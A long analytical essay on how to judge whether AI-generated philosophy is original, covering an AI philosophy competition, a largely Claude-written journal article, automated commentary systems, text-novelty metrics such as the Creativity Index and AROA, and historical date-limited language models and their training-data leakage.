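A model has little room to defend a new idea in one paragraph. In 2026, philosophers began submitting longer machine-written work to the prize committees and journal referees who normally judge human philosophy. A person nearly always picks the topic, writes the prompts or chooses among the drafts, so if an essay contains a new idea, it may be unclear whether the idea came from the model or from that person.

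### The AI Philosophy Competition

Zachary Goodsell and Elliott Thornley of the National University of Singapore organised the first AI Philosophy Competition. Entrants had until 31 October 2026 to submit up to three original essays on any philosophical topic. AI had to generate most of each essay, though the rules allowed some human guidance. Entrants also had to explain in a methodology report how they produced each essay. The prizes are $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000, with another $5,000 for creative methods. The organisers will announce the results at the end of January 2027.

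At least a dozen philosophers are judging, including David Chalmers, Hilary Greaves, John Hawthorne, Branden Fitelson and Kenny Easwaran. The panel has a good chance of noticing an old argument in new wording, as long as the essay reaches a judge who works on the subject.

The competition has no human entries, so a win will show only that one machine-written essay was better than the others. The winning essay could still be worse than an ordinary graduate student's. The organisers could have mixed in unsigned essays of the same length by human philosophers. Without them, the judges' comments may be more informative than their ranking. If Chalmers wrote that he had never seen the winner's argument about consciousness, that would be stronger evidence of a new argument than the first prize.

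A win is also weak evidence of how often models produce good ideas. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 entrants each generate 50 drafts and submit only their best. If models produce an excellent new argument once in 1,000 drafts, the 5,000 drafts should contain about five, and if they do so once in ten drafts, about 500. In either case the judges could see a superb winner, as long as the entrants recognised their best drafts. If the rate is one in ten million, the chance of even one such draft is about 0.05%. An outstanding winner would therefore be strong evidence against the lowest estimates, but it would not show whether models are original often or rarely. The methodology reports would help most if entrants stated how many drafts they discarded.

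Brian Leiter, a philosopher and legal scholar, is ambivalent about the competition. In Leiter Reports' *AI Philosophy Competition*, he calls the judges good but says the panel leans towards fairly technical areas, where one might expect language models to do better. He suggests that the judges might find the essays poor, or might find AI-assisted formal epistemology (the mathematical study of belief and evidence) as good as the real thing. In the second case, he jokes, departments can stop hiring formal epistemologists.

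Judges can check technical arguments more thoroughly than other kinds, so a win in formal epistemology would be fairly trustworthy. But it would be little evidence of how well AI can argue in subjects such as ethics. Strohmaier, too, expects AI to do best where checking is easiest. Entrants who know who the judges are may also choose technical topics that suit those judges.

Autonomous AI agents can enter if a human custodian supplies a name and email address and handles the correspondence. The custodian does not count as the philosophical author. In *A Request from an AI*, Weinberg (2026) describes an email from an agent called Clips, which had generated an essay of about 2,300 words but had no custodian to submit it. According to the accompanying note, the essay came from a single session with the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and no human had supplied any premises.

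If the note is accurate, Clips's essay avoids most of the credit problem. But Weinberg wondered whether someone was tricking him. According to the agent's own account, a person set it up and gave it "one direction", which could have been anything from "do some philosophy" to a detailed thesis. The methodology reports have the same weakness, because they depend on entrants being honest and remembering what they contributed.

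### Pfau's encyclopedia test

The AI researcher Jacob Pfau designed a test that does compare machine ideas with human ones. He set it out in Manifold's *Will an AI produce encyclopedia-worthy philosophy by 2026?*, a question on a website where people bet play money on future events. The test works as follows:

1. Pfau recruits three judges who have a philosophy degree or are studying for one.
2. Each judge reads four short summaries. Three present ideas from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that the judge does not already know, and the fourth presents an idea generated by AI.
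3. The judge ranks the four by how impressed they would be if a peer had come up with them.
4. The AI passes with that judge if its idea does not come last. The answer to the question is "yes" if it passes with at least two of the three judges.

This is an easier test than the title suggests. If the judges ranked the ideas at random, the AI would pass with each of them three times in four. Its chance of passing with at least two would be

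3 × (3/4)² × (1/4) + (3/4)³ ≈ 84%.

An AI idea that was about as impressive as the others would therefore usually succeed. Yet at one point traders put the chance of success at only 15%. If they were considering only the quality of the ideas, that corresponds to roughly a one-in-four chance with each judge. Some may instead have doubted that the test would take place. Pfau planned it for late 2025, and nobody appears to have published a result.

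The choice of encyclopedia ideas also matters. One trader on Manifold objected that Pfau could favour the AI by picking uninspiring entries, and suggested that each judge choose the ideas for the next judge. The rules have judges choose the ideas, though Pfau still has a say in how interesting they should be. But the ideas must be unfamiliar to the judge, which rules out most famous ones, and those would have been harder for the AI to beat.

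Pfau allowed any amount of prompting or fine-tuning, but the prompts could not include ideas from the same subfield as the AI's idea. This rule would stop someone from giving a model most of a new argument about free will and then crediting the model with the rest. Pfau could still choose the AI ideas that seemed most likely to succeed, and he planned to write the summaries so that the source of the ideas was not obvious. A person would therefore have recognised the value of the model's idea and perhaps explained it better than the model did.

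The rules also require the AI's idea to differ from existing ones at least as much as sections of the encyclopedia differ from each other. The summaries mention earlier views so that the judges can see what each idea adds. But Pfau intended to run the test even if there was reasonable doubt about an idea's originality, so a "yes" could come from an old idea that neither he nor the judges had come across.

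### An article in *Philosophy & Public Affairs*

In the summer of 2026, *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, a leading journal of moral and political philosophy, knowingly published an article written mostly by Claude. The journal lists Simon Goldstein of the University of Hong Kong as the author and mentions Claude in the acknowledgements. In *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*, a guest post on Daily Nous dated 13 August, Goldstein compares his part to that of a heavy-handed supervisor who writes with a PhD student.

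Goldstein supplied the article's thesis, narrowed the topic, developed some of the arguments, edited some of Claude's writing, corrected errors and approved the drafts. Claude did the rest. Svensson (2026), in *Borde filosofer använda mer AI?* ("Should philosophers use more AI?"), says Goldstein included a report on how he and Claude had worked. Svensson overstates Claude's role by describing the article as written entirely by Claude.

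The byline doesn't show who deserves the credit either. The journal's editor-in-chief, Jason Brennan, told Svensson that the publisher, Wiley, does not allow AI systems to be authors or co-authors, so Goldstein would have been listed as the sole author even if Claude had come up with every idea in the article.

If the thesis is new, Goldstein deserves the credit for it, while Claude deserves credit for much of the wording. Both worked on the premises, inferential steps and distinctions that make up the arguments, which is where Gettier, for example, made his contribution. Someone would have to go through the prompts and drafts to find out who introduced each step. The article is good evidence that Claude can write publishable philosophy under close supervision, but much weaker evidence that it can originate a philosophical argument.

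The referees' reports do not appear to be public, so it is unclear whether the referees considered the article new, or even knew how Goldstein had produced it. Neither Svensson's article nor Linacre's *Philosophically speaking* (2026) mentions what Goldstein's article argues. According to Svensson, the more than 340 comments on the guest post soon turned to the purpose of philosophy. Many critics also found the article wordy, complicated and clumsily written, which she describes as an old problem in philosophy.

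Svensson discusses the complaint that AI only repeats old ideas in new words. She asks which philosophers can honestly claim to have had a completely new idea, and points out that much of their work is interpretation, analysis and overviews. This is a fair reply to anyone who demands complete novelty. But Goldstein's stated goal is "to discover new, important truths", so it is reasonable to ask what truth the article presents and whether anybody had discovered it before.

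Less than two weeks after the guest post, the journal decided to prohibit AI-authored content. Daily Nous' *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content* quotes Seth Lazar, an associate editor, who says that journals spread new knowledge but also identify talented researchers and give them credentials. He argues that there are other ways to share knowledge but few other ways to give credentials. This is a reasonable ground for the ban, but it would apply even to a highly original article by Claude, so the ban is not evidence about whether the published article was new.

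### What peer review tests

*The Journal of Controversial Ideas* also receives papers that language models have written mostly or entirely, and its editors have begun using a commercial program, Pangram, to detect them. One of the editors asks in the Slovenian newspaper *Delo* why a journal should reject a paper if the best human and AI reviewers agree that it meets the required standards. The question suits this journal because authors who fear for their careers or safety can publish there under pseudonyms. Its readers can't always rely on an author's name, and a pseudonymous paper does little for its author's credentials.

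If the required standards include originality, the editor's argument depends on how well reviewers can judge originality. The editor of a philosophy journal usually sends an unsigned paper to a few specialists and asks whether the argument works, whether the author knows the relevant literature, and whether the point is worth publishing. The specialists can check the logic from the paper itself, but their judgment of originality, like that of the raters in a blind study, depends heavily on what they happen to have read.

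Referees also depend on the author to check whether an argument is new. One commenter at Daily Nous argues that the author has usually thought more deeply about a paper's topic than the referees or editors have. A human author has often spent months reading about the subject and risks embarrassment by presenting an old argument as new. Schwitzgebel contrasts choosing one's own words with passively agreeing to a machine's. Someone who only approves a machine's paper may not have looked for earlier versions of its argument.

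Another commenter there had asked Claude to continue some half-written papers and sometimes could not follow the result. The commenter had always assumed that a difficult passage by a human author would make sense after enough work, but did not have that confidence in Claude's writing. Referees who felt the same way might be especially hard on new arguments, which are often difficult to follow at first.

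Review can also miss simpler problems. The Prindle Institute (2026), an ethics centre at DePauw University, sees signs of a wider breakdown in quality control in an AI-assisted article on medical ethics. It warns that ethical language can make unreliable factual claims look respectable.

An increase in unoriginal submissions can also make publication weaker evidence of originality, even if refereeing doesn't get worse. Weinberg (2026), in *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession's Response to the Use of AI in Research*, reports that AI-generated papers have flooded some journals. Suppose that a journal receives 100 papers, of which 10 are original, and that its referees accept 60% of the original papers and 5% of the others. It will publish 6 original papers and 4 or 5 unoriginal ones, so a published paper has a 57% chance of being original. If another 900 unoriginal papers arrive and the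 referees accept the same percentages, the journal will publish about 50 unoriginal papers, and the chance falls to 11%. These figures are invented to illustrate the effect, and a real journal would run out of pages or become stricter.

Many machine-written sentences have probably passed review already. In Daily Nous' *How Much AI-Generated Text Is In Today's Philosophy Journals?* (2026), Noichl estimates that about 12% of the philosophy published in 2026 involved some AI assistance. He ran an open-source detector on a sample of 11,957 papers, with the detector set to flag only 1% of those from 2021 and 2022, nearly all of which predate ChatGPT. His estimate covers every kind of use, from polishing a human's sentences to writing whole passages, so it doesn't measure how many of the ideas came from a model.

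### The "AI philosopher"

Other researchers have tried to remove the human supervisor. Takeshita and Matsuda (2026), in *AI哲学者* ("AI philosopher"), present a system that writes commentaries on published philosophy papers. They chose commentaries partly because philosophers expect detailed discussion of earlier work, and that literature is hard to collect automatically. A commentary on a single paper can do without most of it.

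The system works in four stages. At each stage a language model writes a draft, evaluates it and revises it once.

1. **Ideas.** The model proposes five commentaries. Each must criticise an inference in the paper, criticise a premise or principle, draw out a further implication, or raise a new objection and answer it. The model scores all five for relevance, originality, strength of argument and significance, then refines the winner.
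2. **Structure.** It plans an introduction, an explanation of the target paper, an argument of 17 to 20 paragraphs and a conclusion. It looks for gaps in the logic, repetition and contradictions.
3. **Outline.** It writes an opening sentence for every paragraph, with notes on how to continue.
4. **Manuscript.** It turns the outline into a commentary of 3,000 to 4,000 words.

After the first stage, the system has few chances to find a new idea. Under the instructions for the last two stages, the model may not add, remove or reorder paragraphs, whereas a human philosopher often finds the best idea while writing and then starts again. The model must also keep strictly to the target paper's terminology and avoid new labels unless they are necessary. These rules probably make the commentaries clearer, but they would discourage a contribution like Steup's, which explained Gettier's cases by introducing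 the terms "lucky guess" and "lucky truth".

Takeshita and Matsuda tested the system on one of their own papers, which concerns thought experiments that are "deceptive" in the sense that a small change to the story can reverse people's intuitions. They interpret Dennett as wanting philosophers to stop relying on such thought experiments. They would rather keep using them and find out which intuition deserves priority, perhaps by consulting AI systems or combining many intuitions. The published sample of the machine's commentary includes the objection that neither method yet gives a persuasive reason to treat the chosen intuition as authoritative.

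That objection is relevant, and a good referee might well have raised it. It also follows a common pattern in which a critic says that a proposed solution has not been shown to solve the problem. Judging whether the commentary adds anything would require looking at how it defends the objection and whether others had already made it.

The researchers ran the system five times with each of three OpenAI models: GPT-5.2, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. GPT-5.2 then graded all 15 commentaries using a rubric for philosophy papers. Its own commentaries had the highest average, over 85 out of 100, and cost about a dollar each. Because a model might favour its own work, the researchers repeated the grading with GPT-5, which also scored GPT-5.2's commentaries highest on average.

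This second grading makes simple favouritism a less likely explanation. It does not show that the commentaries are original, because two models from the same company may both fail to recognise an old argument. The rubric also combines understanding the problem and having original ideas into a single 35-point score. If half of those points were for originality, a commentary with no original ideas could still score above 80.

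The choice of ideas reveals more than the grades. All five of GPT-5.2's final commentaries criticised an inference, and their main ideas were similar. Of the 25 ideas it had considered, 16 criticised an inference, and none raised a new objection and answered it. GPT-5 mini got the lowest average grade, but its ideas were more varied. Perhaps GPT-5.2 kept finding the paper's most serious weakness, as five good referees might. Even so, running the system another hundred times might not produce many more ideas.

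Takeshita and Matsuda also read the commentaries and found the summaries hard to distinguish from a human researcher's. They thought the criticisms were clear and well organised, though sometimes not developed deeply enough. They know the target paper better than anyone, but they had also built the system and knew that it had written the commentaries. Their report appeared in conference proceedings without peer review. The evidence for the system's quality so far comes from its builders and from language models, and Takeshita and Matsuda propose a test closer to blind refereeing as the next step.

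### Pensatura

Graham Clay wants Pensatura, the prototype he made with Caleb Ontiveros, to go beyond commenting on one paper and provide "philosophy on demand" for people with decisions to make. One of his examples is an AI company deciding how much authority to give a research system that helped design the tests used to assess it. The answer depends partly on what a good test result shows, and partly on arguments about risk, responsibility and delegation.

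Pensatura's developers say it divides such a question into many tasks for AI models. In some tasks, the models investigate sources, and the system stores each interpretation with the passage it is based on and any rival readings. In others, they develop arguments and look for objections, either to a premise or to the inference from the premises to the conclusion. When an argument is precise enough, the system can translate it into the language of Lean, a program that checks proofs. It also has tools for estimating probabilities. Finally, it builds an overall answer.

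The system separates what an author actually argued from its own improvements, which could help a great deal in assigning credit. A judge could examine the recorded improvements instead of comparing a finished essay with all its sources. The record would be reliable only if the system interpreted its sources accurately, and an improvement on those sources could already exist in work the system hasn't read.

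Clay writes that the prototype is more impressive than he imagined in 2019, when he first got research access to GPT-2, an early language model. His standard is work that would challenge the best philosophers on a question. No independent evaluation of Pensatura's philosophy appears to exist. The developers use about 2 billion tokens a day and expect to use hundreds of billions by the end of March 2027. A token is around three-quarters of a word, so the current figure equals nearly 190,000 papers of 8,000 words every day. This figure measures effort and expense, and most of the text is presumably intermediate work that nobody will read.

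Weinberg, who published Clay's account, has doubts about treating philosophy as a way of producing answers and about pursuing "philosophical efficiency". He still thinks the system would be fascinating and philosophically important if it came close to working.

In a comment on Leiter Reports' *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers* (2026), A. B. Jimenez-Cordero gives a reason to expect some success. Philosophers learn which arguments fail and why, even if they don't agree on which theory of mind is true. Jimenez-Cordero argues that much of this work is "combinatorial mapping", in which a philosopher tries one objection after another against a claim, or varies a theory to see which problems the new version avoids. AI should become very good at this because the main difficulty is the number of combinations.

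If that is right, a system like Pensatura could find historically new arguments by trying combinations that no human had time to try. But Jimenez-Cordero's description assumes that the philosopher can tell when an objection works. A system might decide this by scoring its own ideas, as the AI philosopher does, but nobody has compared those scores with independent philosophers' judgements.

### Who supplied the idea?

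According to Daily Nous' *Ethics Announces AI Policy*, the journal *Ethics* requires authors who include AI-generated text, images or other content to say which tools they used and how. This disclosure provides some information about credit, but an author who takes an objection from a chatbot and writes it up in their own words may not realise that the rule applies. A commenter on Daily Nous' *Editor of Ethics Floats AI-Use Guidelines* suggests treating a chatbot's specific objection like a colleague's, with a footnote such as "I owe this possible objection to X". That would be more useful than a general statement that the author used Claude, because it would identify the step being credited.

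Authors would still have to be honest about their use of AI, and many don't disclose it. In the Daily Nous discussion of Schwitzgebel's views, a commenter cites research by He and Bu in which only 76 of 75,000 papers disclosed AI assistance.

Researchers could also test a claim about credit by repeating the work without the human's contribution. They could give the same version of Claude the general question behind Goldstein's article, but not his thesis, and ask it for a thesis 200 times. If it never proposed anything like his, they would have good reason to credit him with the idea. If it proposed the same thesis 60 times, his suggestion saved some time but was not essential. They could then supply the thesis but not his corrections, to see how much of the argument Claude could develop alone. They would need to block internet access, or Claude might find the published article. The AI philosopher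 costs a dollar a paper, so even 200 full drafts would be affordable.

Human and AI contributions to a paper can be hard to separate, as a small example shows. In *Ravens and robots*, the economist John Quiggin, writing as John Q (2026), describes using OpenAI's Deep Research, a tool that searches for sources and writes reports, to produce a paper on Carl Hempel's ravens paradox. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "every non-black thing is not a raven". A white shoe is an instance of the second claim, so seeing one should apparently support the first. Most philosophers who have written about the paradox accept that it does, very slightly.

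Quiggin thought of a counterexample, a world that contains one raven and one shoe, each of which may or may not be black. If their colours are independent, an observer learns nothing about the raven from seeing the shoe. When he tried this on Deep Research, he learned that I. J. Good, a collaborator of Alan Turing, had put forward a more complicated version in the 1960s. The tool's responses also supported the majority view, so he had to refine his position. They eventually agreed with him, which he says is usual for language models.

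He eventually argued, more broadly, that the paradox shows nobody can derive probability judgements without some model of the world. He compared Hempel's project with a statistical method that economists promoted in the 1980s as free of theory, although it depended on assumptions they often left unstated. Deep Research then helped him turn this into something that looked like a journal article, which he does not plan to submit.

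The counterexample was new to Quiggin, but Good had already made it. Quiggin supplied the analogy with economics, while the tool supplied references and some of the criticism that improved his argument. A reader who saw only the finished paper could not have told who contributed what. If Quiggin had asked the tool for the paper without first testing his idea, he might have presented Good's argument as his own. Fitelson, a judge in the AI Philosophy Competition, has written about the same paradox and would probably have recognised the argument, but many other referees might not have.

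## Measuring novelty against earlier texts

A referee can recognise an old argument only if they have read it, or something like it. Another method is to compare the argument directly with earlier writing. A computer can do much of this for wording by searching for matching strings. Comparing claims and reasons is harder, and comparing the inferential steps that connect them is hardest.

### Wording

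*AI as Humanity's Salieri* (Lu, Sclar and colleagues, 2024) introduced a Creativity Index that measures how much of a text someone could rebuild from passages already on the web. A program searches a large collection of web pages for every stretch of the text that is at least, say, five words long, and calculates the share of the text's words that are not in any matching stretch. It repeats this with minimum lengths of six words, seven words and so on, then adds up the shares.

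Suppose a 20-word sentence contains one eight-word stretch that is already on the web, and nothing else in it matches. For minimum match lengths of five to eight words, 12 of the 20 words are unmatched, a share of 0.6 at each length. For nine to eleven, all the words are unmatched, so the share is 1. If the program stops at eleven, the sentence scores 4 × 0.6 + 3 × 1 = 5.4 out of 7, while a sentence copied whole would score 0.

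The researchers gave language models the opening sentences of human novel excerpts, poems and speeches and had them continue the texts. They then searched 900 million documents for matching text, excluding documents that copied or quoted the human texts, because famous authors would otherwise have scored zero. Counting only exact matches, the human index was 52.2% higher than the models' for novels, 31.1% higher for poems and 115.3% higher for speeches, an average of 66.2%. Telling ChatGPT to be bold and creative made no significant difference. When the program also counted close paraphrases, the gap for novels grew to 102.5%.

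These models, which included GPT-3 and an early ChatGPT, are now several generations old. GPT-4 was trained on newer and private text missing from the collection, which would have inflated its score, so Lu and colleagues compared its writing with text by other models instead. Humans scored 30.3% higher than GPT-4, but that figure partly measures how similar GPT-4's writing is to other models' writing rather than how much it borrows from people.

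Further training on human preferences lowered the index by 30.1% when only exact matches counted, but by only 8.9% when paraphrases counted too. This suggests that the training narrowed the models' phrasing more than their content. The index mostly measures phrasing in human books as well. *The Hunger Games* scored 35.4% higher than *Twilight*, but that doesn't show which book has more original ideas.

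Models can also produce memorable phrases that nobody seems to have used before. In *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, Shanahan (2025) describes a long conversation with Claude about Kant, time and consciousness. He then asked Claude to play an AI trying to convey its experience of time, without restraining its poetic powers. Claude wrote of "a realm of discrete forevers" and of still pools, each containing the "computed essence" of all the pools before it. Shanahan reports that Google searches at the time found no match for many of the more striking phrases from his conversations with models. He uses this against the view that a model cannot have its own words, since it is unclear whose words these would otherwise be.

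That is a fair reply about the words, though he doesn't say how many phrases he searched for. The idea behind them may have older precedents, such as the Buddhist image of Indra's net, in which every jewel reflects all the others. Shanahan's questions also supplied some of the ideas. In another conversation he asked Claude about the theory that a language model plays many possible characters at once, and Claude elaborated on it. Claude also influenced Shanahan, who says that conversations with it inspired much of his paper.

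An argument can be old even if every sentence in it is new. Consider this story:

> Priya hears on the radio that her neighbour has won the village marrow prize. She knows that her neighbour keeps bees, so she concludes that a beekeeper has won. But the announcer misread the card. The winner is Priya, who inherited a hive this morning and hasn't heard about it yet.

The story is Gettier's ten-coins case with different details, but it would probably score high on the Creativity Index, even with paraphrases counted, because few people have written about marrows and beehives in this context. Searching for matching strings, as Schwitzgebel did to check whether the Dennett model had copied, would not detect the borrowing. Gettier's paper, meanwhile, would lose points for quoting the definitions of knowledge that it refutes.

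### Rare claims

In *Argument Rarity-based Originality Assessment for AI-Assisted Writing*, Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026) assess more than an essay's wording. Their method, AROA, treats originality as rarity within a set of essays on the same topic.

1. **Extraction.** A language model lists each essay's claims, reasons, evidence, counterarguments and rebuttals, and notes which of them support or answer which.
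2. **Comparison.** Another program turns each item into a list of 768 numbers, arranged so that items with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. **Rarity of content.** For each claim, AROA finds the five most similar claims in the set. The claim's rarity is 1 minus its average similarity to those five. If the average similarity is 0.96, for instance, the rarity is 0.04. The same calculation gives the rarity of the evidence.
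4. **Structure and depth.** AROA estimates how unusual the essay's structure is from features such as the number of reasons per claim. A depth score rises if the essay has layers of support and answers the objections it raises.
5. **Quality.** A language model rates whether the essay is coherent and whether its reasons support its claims, ignoring style. The average is a number between 0 and 1.
6. **Final score.** AROA puts the two content rarities, the structural rarity and the depth score on a common scale, on which the average essay gets 0. It averages them and multiplies the result by the quality score.

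The researchers applied this to 1,375 essays by school students and 1,000 by language models. Half the topics were about car-free cities and the other half were about the American Electoral College.

| Average score | Students | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Claim rarity | 0.170 | 0.037 |
| Evidence rarity | 0.092 | 0.048 |
| Structural rarity | 4.99 | 4.80 |
| Depth | 5.09 | 5.16 |
| Quality | 0.609 | 0.998 |
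| Final score | −0.015 | −0.001 |

The models' essays were far more coherent than the students' and about as complex, but their claims were only about a fifth as rare. This fits the evidence that different models tend to produce the same ideas. But the comparison put the models at a disadvantage. Each had three student essays as examples and the same source material as the students, and none was asked for an unusual position. Most of the models, including PaLM 2 and GPT-4, were also old by 2026.

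The final scores are probably nearly equal because of how the researchers calculated them. AI essays had a quality score of almost 1, so their final scores should be close to their average rarity and depth on the common scale. If the researchers had put all 2,375 essays on one scale, the AI average would be about −0.4, judging by the rarity figures in the table. Scaling the two groups separately should instead give an AI average near 0, because it would remove most of the difference between the groups.

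Inoshita and colleagues also report a correlation of −0.67 between quality and claim rarity, which they interpret to mean that original claims make an essay harder to keep coherent. But if they calculated it across students and models together, the gap between the two groups would by itself produce a correlation of about −0.64, even if quality and rarity were unrelated within each group. The figure is therefore poor evidence that original writers have to sacrifice coherence.

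Another problem with multiplying by quality is that, among essays of below-average rarity, AROA gives higher scores to worse reasoning. For example, an unoriginal essay that scores −1 on the common scale stays at −1 if its reasoning is perfect but rises to −0.5 if its quality is 0.5.

Even with better arithmetic, a rare claim may be neither new nor good. In one of the highest-scoring student essays, the student argues that a car-free city would be less stressful and give people more exercise, then asks how anyone would get to work in the rain. People have often made these points, but few of the other students did. A historically new claim can also score badly, because if 500 AI essays all contained it, its rarity would be close to zero. The argument about free acts and the zip fastener would probably score very well, because no other essay in the set would mention zip fasteners and the argument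 is coherent, with premises that support its conclusion.

The researchers haven't compared AROA's scores with experts' judgements of originality. When they repeated the scoring with different language models, the final scores agreed only moderately, with an average correlation of 0.47.

To assess philosophy, AROA would also need a different way of comparing claims. "Justified true belief is knowledge" and "Justified true belief is not knowledge" have almost the same words and the same subject, so a program that compares meanings in this way might well count them as similar. If it did, it would group Gettier's argument with the view he refuted. A more useful program would compare how the premises lead to the conclusion, and would match the beekeeper case with Gettier's case of the man with ten coins.

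### Searching for predecessors

For now, that kind of recognition depends mostly on a prior-source search, in which a person, perhaps with an AI tool, looks for the same argument in earlier writing. Such a search can be useful. Quiggin had his own objection to the ravens paradox, and Deep Research led him to I. J. Good's earlier one. A search is especially worthwhile when the problem is famous, since many people will already have had the obvious thoughts about it.

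A search can show conclusively that an argument is not historically new if it finds an earlier text containing the argument. Someone has to read that text to confirm this, because AI tools sometimes invent or misdescribe their sources. John Q warns that these tools' citations need checking, and adds that human authors also copy citations from earlier papers without checking them, errors included.

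As with Gettier's paper, the result of a search depends on what the searchers count as the same argument. Readers of Quiggin's post soon disputed his example, a world containing only one raven and one shoe. He is right that if someone looks at the shoe because it is a shoe, they learn nothing about the raven from its colour. But one commenter pointed out that if someone looks through all the non-black things and finds only a shoe, they learn that the raven is black.

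How the observer finds the shoe matters, as a variation shows. Suppose the raven and the shoe each have a 50% chance of being black, independently of each other, and someone picks a non-black thing at random. Before they see what it is, the chance that the raven is black is one in three, because there are three equally likely ways for at least one of the two to be non-black, and the raven is black in only one of them. If the thing turns out to be the shoe, the chance rises to two in three. Someone searching for a predecessor to Quiggin's objection would therefore have to know whether to look for any example with independent colours or for one that also explains how the observer found the shoe, since an earlier author might have had one without the other.

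A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret. Suppose that 5% of a model's arguments are historically new and that searchers miss an existing source 30% of the time. Both numbers are invented. Out of 1,000 arguments, 50 are new and 950 are old. The searchers find sources for 665 of the old arguments and miss them for the other 285. They therefore report "no source found" for 335 arguments, of which only 50 are new:

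0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.30) = 0.05 ÷ 0.335 ≈ 15%.

The result depends on how common new arguments are and how thorough the searchers are.

| Arguments that are new | Old sources missed | Chance that an argument is new if searchers find no source |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30% | 3% |
| 5% | 30% | 15% |
| 5% | 10% | 34% |
| 5% | 1% | 84% |
| 20% | 30% | 45% |

If 5% of the arguments are new, an argument for which no source is found is more likely to be new than old only if searchers miss fewer than about one old source in 19. If a second search also missed 30% of sources, independently of the first, the two together would miss only 9%, and the chance that such an argument is new would rise from 15% to 37%. In practice, two searchers often miss the same sources. If both look only at English-language journals, neither will find Dharmottara's mirage or Peter of Mantua's runner.

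Searchers can also make the opposite mistake and report a source that contains a different argument, as someone in 1963 would have done by dismissing Gettier's paper because of Russell's clock. If they did this for a fifth of the new arguments, they would wrongly discard 10 of the 50, and the chance that an argument was new when they found no source for it would fall to about 12%.

Researchers could fairly easily estimate how often searchers miss a source. They could take 50 arguments from obscure texts, rewrite them with new examples, and mix them in with the machine's arguments. If the searchers found sources for 35 of the 50, their miss rate would be 30%. The rewriting is important because a search engine will easily find an old argument in its original wording.

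### Models that stop at a date

A model trained only on text from before a certain date makes some of this searching unnecessary. Researchers give it a problem and see whether it reaches an idea first published after that date. If the training data contains no later text by mistake, the model can't have taken the idea from that publication. Researchers can also choose an idea that later readers found valuable.

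Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, propose testing models in this way on later inventions and discoveries, such as Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent and Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers. They cite Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that language models can't generate new explanatory hypotheses like general relativity, because Einstein had little observational data from which to find a pattern. A date-limited model that reached the theory would be strong evidence against his claim.

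No existing model of this kind seems strong enough for such a test. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained one called TypewriterLM and compared several others on easy school science questions. Guessing would get about 25% right on a four-option multiple-choice test.

| Model | Training text ends | Parameters (adjustable numbers in the model) | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
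| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.2 billion | 30.3% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 0.3 billion | 33.9% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, for comparison | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% |

Part of the problem is a shortage of text. Mr. Chatterbox was trained on 28,035 Victorian books, or about 2.9 billion tokens, according to Willison (2026). TypewriterLM was trained on 54 billion tokens and talkie on 260 billion. Much of this text is also full of scanning errors. In controlled experiments by Levine and colleagues, a model trained on ordinary scans of old books learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same books.

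Talkie's best results so far are modest, but they involve Python, a modern programming language absent from its training text. The researchers showed it a few Python programs and asked it to write others. It got some right, but only very short programs or small changes to the examples. Given a program that encodes a message by shifting each letter forward five places, it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. This suggests that it could apply the idea of reversing an operation in a notation it hadn't been trained on.

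In April 2026, Levine and colleagues estimated that they could collect more than a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. That would be a large improvement, but in 2023 philosophers rated a model of that generation well below professors. If the historical model failed to anticipate a later philosophical argument, the failure would be weak evidence of what the best models of 2026 can do.

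Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin" of talkie, with the same design but trained on web text instead of old books. Such a twin could help researchers interpret a date-limited model's failures in philosophy. If the twin was trained on text about Russell's stopped clock and still couldn't explain why the example matters, the date-limited model's failure to invent the example would show mainly that both models were weak.

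#### Leakage

Keeping later text out of a model's training is difficult. Talkie's training text should have ended in 1930, but the model contains information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, some of the Second World War and the division of Germany. Later information can enter through misdated documents, or through modern introductions and footnotes to old books. Modern scanning software can also insert recent facts. TimeCapsuleLLM sometimes produces the phrase "Digitized by Google", and according to the model card *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard version of GPT-1900 was trained on some text written after 1900.

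Further training can bring in modern habits as well. To turn talkie into a conversation partner, its developers had one version of Claude grade its answers and another hold practice conversations with it. After this kind of training, an earlier, smaller talkie wrote in the style of online lists. The risk for a test in philosophy is that a modern grader would reward ways of arguing that became common only after the cutoff, such as testing definitions with short, odd stories. Luo and colleagues used a stricter method, training TypewriterLM on answers containing only words from a passage written before 1913, plus a short list of function words such as "the" and "this". But Claude wrote the questions for their first thousand examples, which human reviewers then checked.

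Researchers usually look for leaks by measuring how probable a model rates descriptions of historical events. Luo and colleagues collected 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. Date-limited models generally rated events after their cutoffs as less probable, while an ordinary modern model's ratings changed little over time. But lower ratings for later events may not rule out a leak. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a classical Chinese model with a cutoff of 1840, reports that other models of older Chinese text also gave lower ratings to the later years in year-by-year histories, including one model trained on the history used in the test.

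These checks can reveal large leaks, but a philosophical argument can leak through a single paragraph. A model with a cutoff of 1962 might learn Gettier's 1963 argument from an editor's introduction to a later reprint of Russell, and still assign the moon landing as low a probability as it should.

Researchers have also tried cheaper substitutes for a date-limited model. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) describes simulating a cutoff by prompting a modern model to answer as though it had learned nothing after a certain year. The model's training has already included the later ideas, so this method can't show that the model would have reached them alone. *IdeaScientist* (2026) describes a system that can search only papers published before 1 January 2026, and scores the system's research ideas against later papers. The researchers also gave five models the titles of ten later papers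 and asked what the papers contained. They acknowledge that the models may still have learned about some of the later papers in training.

#### Leading questions

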